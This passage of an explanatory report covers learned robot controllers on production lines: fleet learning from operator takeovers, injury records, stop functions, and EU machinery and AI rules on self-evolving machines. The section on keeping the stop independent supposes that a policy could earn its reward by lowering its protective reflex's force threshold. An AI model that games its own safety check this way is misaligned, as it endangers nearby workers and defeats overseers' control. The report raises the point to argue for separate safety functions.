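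The livestream is still better evidence than the pilot announcement, because viewers could watch the line and at least one fault became public. Zhang also reports that engineers had fixed about 60 problems since the robots arrived on a secondary line in December, including sensor errors that made robots collide and incompatible communication software that lost commands. Longcheer's robotics manager, Li Long, told Zhang that engineers still have to train the robots for every new application, which casts doubt on the idea that a line worker can teach a robot a new job in tens of minutes.

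None of these accounts documents workers' corrections changing a policy on the Longcheer line. Two later announcements report no such changes either. Gasgoo's *AgiBot Deploys Robots on Smartphone Production Lines* (2026) describes plans for dozens of robots at Lens Technology, and its *AgiBot Lands a Major Customer in Semiconductor Packaging* (2026) reports the first robots at a chip-testing plant in Shanghai.

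### Robots that learn from people after installation

AgiBot researchers have published results on learning from takeovers, but none from Longcheer. In *Learning while Deploying* (2026), 16 two-armed robots shared their experience, including human interventions, to improve one policy for eight tasks. The policy reached an average success rate of 95%. The tasks included restocking groceries and jobs that took three to five minutes, and the longer tasks improved most. A 95% success rate would be too low for most production lines, but getting one policy to handle eight tasks is harder than using a separate policy for each step, as at Pohang.

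*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a larger trial, with up to 96 robots. The starting policy learned from human demonstrations and takeovers. After that, operators only marked each attempt as a success or a failure and reset the workspace. On a phone-packaging task, successes rose from 95 of 120 test attempts (79.2%) to 118 of 120 (98.3%). The test robots had not taken part in the training.

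A failure label doesn't show which movement was wrong, so the system examines the moments before the end of the attempt. It takes up to three seconds of images and joint positions and finds the ten most similar stretches among successful attempts by any of the robots. Training then repeats the actions from those stretches more often. The search leaves out the last third of a second of the failed attempt because the label may come late and the robot may have continued after the task failed.

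This is another fixed rule for credit assignment. If a robot drops a phone, the three seconds probably include the bad grasp. But if it folds a flap badly at the start and the lid fails to close a minute later, the search will find good examples of closing lids and none of folding flaps.

The trial also provides a fault rate, which is rarely reported. With 96 robots running, a local fault occurred every 22 minutes on average, or about once per 35 hours for each robot. Faults took up only 1.3% of total robot time because the other robots kept working. On a production line where each robot feeds the next, one fault could stop them all.

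Evertiq's *Reimagine Robotics goes public with robots that ‘learn on the job’* (2026) comes closest to describing ordinary workers teaching robots in a factory. It covers a start-up whose robots can be shown a task, watched and corrected on the spot by workers. At a plastics company, the robots tend 3D printers overnight, and the customer's own staff have automated further steps such as washing and drying. At a second site, three robots take apart used hard drives alongside people. The article relies on a media release and gives no success rates, correction counts or comparisons, so it is evidence that customers are trying this way of working but not of how well it works.

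### Control loops that operators leave in manual

Process plants have a much longer record of people overruling automatic control. A refinery or chemical plant has hundreds or thousands of simple feedback loops, each of which adjusts a valve or similar device to hold a temperature, flow or level at its setpoint. An operator can switch any loop to manual and set the device directly.

Desborough and Miller of the automation company Honeywell published the best-known audit in 2002, in *Increasing Customer Value of Industrial Control Performance Monitoring*. They assessed about 26,000 control loops and rated only a third as excellent or acceptable. Another 36%, more than 9,000 loops, were effectively not under automatic control. Some were in manual, and others had a valve stuck at its limit. The audit shows that plants don't always use the automatic control they install, but it is more than 20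 years old and covers fixed controllers, so it doesn't measure how often operators take over from learned ones.

Operators may put a control loop in manual for reasons other than distrust. A sticking valve can make even a well-designed controller swing back and forth, and switching the controller off may keep the plant steady. A faulty sensor has a similar effect. Many plants also have advanced control, software that coordinates several loops using a model of the process. The model becomes outdated when engineers replace equipment or change the feedstock, and the software may then make the wrong adjustments. Operators also tend to switch the software off when they can't tell why it is making an adjustment.

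Operators who don't trust advanced control can also restrict it without switching it off. It works within limits that the operator sets, and the operator can narrow them until it can barely move anything, while the log still shows the controller as on. An engineer who wants to measure reliance on a learned controller should therefore record how much freedom it had as well as how long it ran. On the cable arm, the equivalent would be an operator who turns the speed down to 10% and never takes over.

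### A learned controller on a distillation column

In early 2022, the control-systems company Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR let a policy trained by reinforcement learning run part of a chemical plant for 35 days. It operated the valves of a distillation column, which separates liquids by boiling. Existing automatic methods had not worked for this job, so experienced operators had been setting the valves by hand. The policy had to keep the product within specification and the liquid at a safe level while making good use of waste heat.

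The plant later passed to ENEOS Materials, which formally adopted the controller in 2023 after about a year of use. The companies reported roughly 40% less steam consumption than under manual control. A year of operation is far stronger evidence of durability than five hours, because it includes changes in the weather and in the plant itself. The saving is less certain, because the companies compared the controller with earlier manual operation and did not run an identical column by hand at the same time.

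Yokogawa trained the policy in advance on a simulation of the plant, not on feedback from operators as they worked. A chemical process also suits a learned controller in ways that cable insertion doesn't, because temperatures and levels usually change over minutes. Operators have time to notice a bad trend and take back control of the valves, and a half-second delay hardly matters. But a mistake may take an hour to show up in the product, which makes it much harder to tell which earlier action caused it.

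### What operators think

Reports from production lines contain very little from the people who work beside the machines. The Pohang paper includes a survey, but its 50 participants judged photographs of solder joints. They saw two motors soldered by the robot and four soldered by people, and picked the two that looked best. The robot's motors received 78 of the 100 votes. More than half of the participants were engineers, and some worked for Neuromeka. Nobody asked whether the operator trusted the arms or found them tiring to work with.

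Interviews can reveal differences that a log would miss. Sauppé and Mutlu (2015), in *The Social Impact of a Robot Co-Worker in Industrial Settings*, studied three factories that used Baxter, a two-armed robot with a face on a screen. Operators who worked with it every day tended to treat it as a kind of colleague, while managers and maintenance staff mostly regarded it as equipment. Workers could teach Baxter by moving its arms, but it then repeated a program and did not learn from later corrections, so the study can't show how people feel about a machine that does.

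At Longcheer, the published opinions come from managers. Li told Zhang that he hoped every problem would appear during the livestream, because each one brought wider use closer. A worker who clears the stacked tablets may see it differently. Independent interviewers would need to ask operators why they take over, whether they report their own late reactions, and whether anyone tells them when the policy changes.

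### Missing comparisons and takeover rates

Companies choose which trials to publish, and this alone can produce impressive figures. If 20 factories each make 100 attempts with a policy that succeeds 98% of the time, the chance that at least one factory records no failures is about 94%. If only that factory issues a press release, readers will see a success rate of 100%, and the figure will be accurate for that trial. The Siemens paper is valuable partly because it reports disappointing results.

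Most of these reports also lack a control group. Kim and colleagues compared the robot with 37 timed cycles from three experienced workers, which is enough to compare speed but not failure rates. Humanoid's frozen policy is a proper control for the effect of training, but it can't show whether a robot does better than a person or a conventional machine. None of the trials described here alternated the learned controller between two similar stations. A factory with two such stations could swap their roles every week so that differences in parts and staff even out.

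The most serious gap is the takeover rate. RECAP's developers reported that a factory used boxes their robot had made, but that doesn't show how often a person had to help. *Habilis-β* (2026) offers a simple way to report this. The robot repeats its task for a fixed time, typically an hour, and the researchers count an intervention whenever it exceeds a time limit or an operator stops it and has to help it recover. They report both the work completed and how long the robot ran without help.

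For a controller that learns from people, the record would also need to include the policy version at each intervention and the operator's reason for intervening. Without the version, an intervention rate averaged over a month could hide a bad update.

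## Injury records and the safety rules

An operator who steps in to help a machine may be closer to it than at any other time in the shift. Injury records mostly concern robots that repeat programmed movements, but many of the accidents happened when someone was clearing a fault, doing repairs or checking the robot's work. Operators of learned controllers give much of their feedback in the same situations.

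### Deaths and severe injuries

The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health counted 41 robot-related deaths from 1992 to 2017, or about three every two years, according to its *Robotics in the Workplace*. The ISHN trade article *The human robot interface* adds that 83% of the robots were stationary and that 78% of the deaths came from a robot striking the person.

Since 2015, US employers have had to report every work injury that leads to an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission. In these reports, *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) identified 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 accidents with 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused 23 accidents with 27 injuries, mainly broken legs and feet.

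Robots account for about one in a thousand of the severe injuries that employers report to the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Electrical Contractor's *OSHA releases seven year lookback on workplace accidents* gives a total of 70,206 reports for 2015 to 2021. OSHA acknowledges that the data are incomplete.

Compensation claims also include less serious harm. In *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001-2020*, 57.9% of claims came from contact with objects and equipment, and 20.6% from overexertion and similar strain. About three quarters of the claims involved robot arms in workspaces shared with people. More people may work in shared workspaces than in fenced ones, and for longer, so this figure doesn't show that shared workspaces are more dangerous.

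*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) covers 369 accidents in South Korea from 2009 to 2019 in which robots injured operators. The robot caught or crushed part of the body in 52% of them and collided with the person in 36%. The yearly number ranged from 27 to 49, though the paper gives the lowest year as 2007, before its data begin.

Maintenance accounted for 43% of the accidents, and installation or preparation for 11%. The other 46% happened while the robot was operating, but Lee and colleagues describe these as involving abnormal jobs too. Typical examples were checking whether the products were in good order, and removing debris without properly stopping the robot. The paper has no separate figure for teaching a robot.

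Lee and colleagues attribute 237 of the 369 accidents to unsafe behaviour, such as entering a dangerous area. This classification can hide a design problem. If debris builds up and has to be removed every hour, a proper stop each time may take longer than the production schedule allows.

Other machinery shows a similar pattern. Asia Business Daily's *Half of 'Kkiim' Accidents Occur During Repair and Maintenance... Inadequate Protective Measures* covers 272 official reports on fatal entrapments in South Korean factories from 2016 to 2019. About 54% happened during repair, maintenance, cleaning and other non-routine work. For robots, the likely reason is that people who program, test or repair them temporarily enter space where normally only the robot operates, as *Analysis of the Impact of Human–Cobot Collaborative Manufacturing Implementation* describes.

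### Accidents during repairs and checks

*How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) describes one of the earliest deaths caused by a robot, at a Ford plant in Michigan where robots picked parts from shelves. When the automated inventory system had a problem on 25 January 1979, a worker climbed into the racks to fetch parts himself, and a robot struck and killed him.

In 1984, a die-casting operator died in an accident with a hydraulic robot that took metal parts out of a casting machine and passed them to a trimmer. He had 15 years of experience in die casting but had taken a one-week robotics course only three weeks earlier, according to *Novel Robotic Arm Working-Area AI Protection System*. He entered the robot's working range to do maintenance, according to the summary of the official investigation on OSHA's robotics page. The back of the robot then pinned him against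 a steel safety pole.

People tend to watch a robot's gripper, but its rear end moves too. When a policy learns a new route for the gripper, it can create a new trapping point behind the arm. The headset that Jiang and colleagues gave their operators would not have shown this hazard, because it previewed only the gripper's path.

On 5 February 2019, an employee who was troubleshooting a laser entered the laser machine and closed its interlocked door. The robot arm then struck the employee and ruptured their intestines, according to The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*, which relies on an OSHA document.

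An interlock stops a machine from running while the door is open, but it can't detect that someone has closed the door from the inside. It is unclear from the summary whether closing the door allowed the arm to start, but designers have to prevent that, for example with a sensor inside the enclosure or a lock that the worker takes in with them.

In 2023, a company that installs industrial robots sent an employee to check whether a robot in Goseong, South Korea, was working properly. SunStar's *Robot crushes worker to death* reports that its arms seized him and pressed him against a conveyor belt, and he died of head and chest injuries. In March of that year, a robot at a car-parts factory in Gunsan had seriously injured another worker who was examining it. According to the Daily Herald, police thought the Goseong death was more likely caused by human error than by a fault in the machine.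 That early judgement does not explain why the robot could move while someone was within reach.

### What the records leave out

Injury records don't include the hours people spend near robots, so they don't show how dangerous each kind of work is per hour. Suppose 54% of accidents happen during maintenance and setup. If these jobs take up 5% of the time people spend near robots, an hour of them is about 22 times as dangerous as an hour of other work. If they take up half the time, it is only about 1.2 times as dangerous.

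Worldwide robot counts can't fill this gap. Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026) gives the number of machines, but not how long people work near them. One robot may run behind a fence all week while another works beside people for an hour a day.

The count of robot accidents depends on the search method. A search for "robot" in OSHA's *Accident Search Results* returns a death in February 2024 in which a robot arm crushed an employee's chest, but also a death from natural causes in April 2023. Researchers therefore have to read each case, and they will still miss accidents whose descriptions use another word, such as "manipulator".

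The entries also omit the kind of controller. An investigator may write that an arm "moved unexpectedly" without recording whether a fixed program, a learned policy or a person was controlling it. For a learned policy, the record also needs the version, because engineers may have replaced it by the time the investigation starts.

None of these records contains a factory injury from 2025 or 2026 that investigators traced to a learned policy or a humanoid. This is very weak evidence of safety because the US death count ends in 2017, the Korean data in 2019 and the study of severe injuries in 2022. Injury records also leave out near misses. Engineers at Longcheer fixed sensor errors that had made robots collide, but such collisions are recorded as injuries only if they hurt someone.

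Showing that learned controllers are as safe as programmed ones would require a very large number of operating hours. If programmed robots caused one severe injury per 100 million hours, engineers would need to run learned controllers for about 300 million hours without one to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate is no higher. A hundred robots running day and night would take more than 340 years to accumulate those hours. For now, the case for the safety of learned controllers has to rest on how engineers limit and stop them.

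### Stops, operating modes and enabling devices

ISO 10218 is the main international standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the complete installation, including guards and sensors. ISO published new editions of both in 2025.

The standard distinguishes emergency stops, which people trigger, from automatic protective stops. Stops also differ in what happens to the power:

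- An uncontrolled stop cuts power to the motors immediately, and the brakes bring the arm to rest.
- A controlled stop uses the motors to slow the arm and then cuts their power.
- A monitored standstill leaves the power on while a safety function checks that the arm doesn't move.

In automatic mode, the robot works at production speed with its safeguards active. In manual mode, a person may have to stand beside the arm to teach or test it, so the normal limit is 250 mm per second. At that speed, the arm travels 100 mm during a reaction time of 0.4 s. An optional manual mode allows higher speeds under stricter conditions.

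The person also has to hold a three-position enabling switch in its middle position. The arm stops if they let go or squeeze harder, because a frightened person may do either.

Releasing an enabling switch stops the arm, but releasing a SpaceMouse may let the arm start moving by itself if the system then hands control back to the policy. A SpaceMouse therefore can't replace an enabling switch for anyone within reach of the arm.

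The speed limit also affects training. If an operator has to enter the cell and demonstrate a correction at 250 mm per second, behaviour cloning may teach the policy to slow down during that part of the task. The operator can avoid this by making corrections from outside the guarded area at production speed, or engineers can speed up the recorded movements before training.

Similar requirements will apply in the European Union from 20 January 2027, when *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces the Machinery Directive. Under the regulation, the emergency stop must work in every operating mode, and designers may use it only as a backup to other safeguards. If someone has to work with a guard open, the machine may move only at reduced risk and only while a person keeps operating a control.

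### Keeping the stop independent of the policy

Suppose a policy fails to detect a reaching hand in 1 of 1,000 cases and a separate scanner misses it in 1 of 100,000. If the errors are independent, both occur in 1 of 100 million cases. If the stop relied on the policy's interpretation of its camera images instead of the scanner, it would fail whenever the policy did, in 1 of 1,000 cases.

Two systems are rarely fully independent. Soldering smoke could obscure both a camera and a scanner, and a power fault could disable both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. They reduce the risk by using different kinds of sensors and designing the system so that a loss of power or signal stops the arm.

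Training is another reason to keep the learned policy separate from the protective reflex. Humanoid's robots lose the reward for finishing a task when the reflex stops them, so they learn to trigger it less often. That is useful if they learn to hit things less hard. But if the policy could also change the reflex's force threshold, it could get the same reward by making the reflex less sensitive.

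The measured stopping distances also stay valid after retraining, within the tested limits, if the stop function is separate from the policy, whereas each retraining of a policy that includes the stop could change when the arm stops.

The European Union's rules don't prohibit machine learning in safety functions, but they require that nothing prevents the machine from stopping after it receives a stop command, and that errors in the control logic don't lead to hazardous situations.

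The emergency plan has to include a way to free a trapped person, because an arm that has pinned someone against a pole may keep them pinned if its brakes lock when it stops. The Machinery Regulation allows for this by requiring emergency stops to trigger or permit protective movements where necessary.

### The Machinery Regulation and learning machines

The conformity check depends on what the machine learning does. A **notified body** is an independent organisation that a government has authorised to assess products.

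| Function | Who assesses it |
| --- | --- |
| Safety function with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning | A notified body, always |
| Conventional device that detects people, or a logic unit for safety functions | The manufacturer, if it fully applies suitable harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body |
| Policy with no safety function, in a machine that is not on the Regulation's list | The manufacturer |

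If the self-evolving safety function is built into a larger machine, the notified body has to assess only that function. A cable-insertion policy with a separate, conventional safety system would therefore normally not need this assessment, but a neural network that stops the arm when it detects a person could need it.

The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear which systems the term covers. Intertek (2025), a certification company with a commercial interest in a broad reading, argues that the term is broader than many engineers assume and may include models that no longer change after training. If Intertek is right, freezing a person-detection network would not exempt it from outside assessment.

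For machines with self-evolving behaviour that can operate with some autonomy, the European Union also requires that:

- the machine does not act outside its defined task and movement space;
- software-based safety systems can record data on their safety decisions, which the responsible party keeps for a year;
- people can correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.

The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover foreseeable hazards from the way the machine is intended to evolve. The control system must also prevent the operator or the machine from changing settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, including during learning. For example, an operator's correction may teach a robot arm a faster route but must not raise the speed limit that protects people.

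The ergonomic rules, which are just as relevant to feedback, require manufacturers to reduce operators' fatigue and stress as far as possible, taking into account the principle of avoiding "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". Having someone watch an arm for a whole shift in case it makes a mistake is hard to reconcile with that principle. Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must also communicate its planned actions in a way the operator can understand.

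Manufacturers don't yet have all the supporting documents. Once the EU has published a reference to a harmonised standard, a machine that meets the standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. In April 2026, the European Commission was still preparing its first decision on such standards, according to draft minutes of the Machinery Expert Group (2026). The consultancy IBF Solutions notes that the published chapters of the Commission's guide are drafts and may change.

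The Regulation exempts machines specially designed for temporary research use in a laboratory. A trial on a production line doesn't qualify just because its purpose is research.

### Human oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, stop it safely and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

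This duty doesn't currently apply directly to machinery. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery into the group of products that follow their own sector's rules. The European Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's technical duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight. These additions must apply by 2 August 2028.

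KAN, the German body that represents occupational safety in standardisation, says in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the amendment's sponsors presented it at short notice and that it remained contentious for a long time. EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that a manufacturer should no longer need separate assessments under two laws, but that the practical effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

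Unless the Commission acts early, the new AI requirements will start to apply about 18 months after the Machinery Regulation does. During that gap, the general rules on stopping, control and ergonomics will apply, but no rule specific to machinery will mention automation bias.

The new requirements will apply to a learned policy only if it counts as high-risk AI. The European Union has also narrowed the meaning of a safety function to one intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software that only improves performance or convenience has no such function, but it can still count as a safety component if its failure would endanger someone. An insertion policy is less likely to meet that test if a separate system keeps people safe whatever the policy does.

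Making operators aware of automation bias will not be enough, since the warning in Li and colleagues' experiment also led people to reject correct advice. The Commission could set a stronger requirement by having manufacturers test whether operators catch errors at a realistic failure rate and workload.

### When a correction changes an approved policy

Under the Machinery Regulation, a **substantial modification** is a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The change must also require either additional guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or additional measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

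Suppose workers correct the cable arm until it swings around an obstacle, and its elbow now reaches into a walkway. If the factory has to add a scanner and change the safety controller, and the manufacturer had not planned for this, the change probably counts as substantial under the European Union's rules. Whoever makes a substantial change takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected machine, including the conformity assessment, so those duties could fall to the factory.

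Many harmful updates would not meet that definition. A policy that starts to drop parts may be dangerous even if restoring the old version fixes the problem. Engineers therefore need to recheck more than the legal definition covers.

| What the update changed | What to recheck |
| --- | --- |
| Speed, acceleration or reach | Stopping time and distance, unless a separate controller enforces limits that engineers have already tested |
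| Route or posture of the arm | Places where any part of the arm could trap someone |
| Force or grip | Contact forces, and whether the robot can drop or throw a part |
| How sharply the policy responds to errors | Stability with the longest delay in the loop |
| When the robot stops, resumes or asks for help | Where people will be standing, and whether it can start unexpectedly |
| Which parts it fails on | Confidence displays, warnings and operator training |

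Retraining adjusts a network's shared parameters, so a correction at one hole can change the arm's behaviour at another. Engineers therefore need a fixed set of tests that covers the whole task, not just the corrected movement, and includes situations the old policy handled well.

Researchers who study accidents also need to know which software version was running. The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to enable a log of interventions and uploaded safety software versions for five years after each upload. But the log is only for demonstrating conformity to an authority that makes a reasoned request, so it won't automatically help them. A policy without a safety function may also fall outside this requirement, so a factory should keep its own record of every policy version.

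### Frozen models and bounded updates

The case for freezing a policy is that people then use the version engineers tested. Operators can learn its weak points, investigators can reproduce its behaviour after an accident, and a bad correction on one shift can't change how it behaves on the next.

However, a frozen policy keeps its faults, and workers may have to approach the machine each time one occurs. Suppose a robot runs 1,000 cycles per shift and jams in 1% of them. Workers would have to clear it ten times a shift, or 2,500 times in 250 shifts. If updating the policy with their corrections reduced jams to 0.2%, they would clear it 500 times over the same period. Given how often injuries happen during such work, refusing the update could be more dangerous than accepting it.

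Bounded updates are a compromise in which the manufacturer sets limits on movement, speed and force in advance, and a separate controller enforces them. Corrections can change the policy only within those limits. These changes are less likely to count as a substantial modification because the manufacturer has already foreseen and assessed them.

Limits on a robot arm's position, speed and force don't cover every hazard. An arm may stay within its permitted space and speed while pointing a hot soldering iron towards a worker or holding a heavy part insecurely. A sharp cable tip can injure an eye even when the arm stays within its force limit. The factory still needs guards or suitable tools for such risks, and it has to test the task as a whole.

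On a line where people work close to the robot, it is sensible to freeze the safety functions and update the policy in batches. The factory can collect corrections during the day, retrain the policy overnight and test it before the next shift. It should keep the previous version ready and tell operators what has changed. Updating the policy every few minutes leaves no time for those checks.
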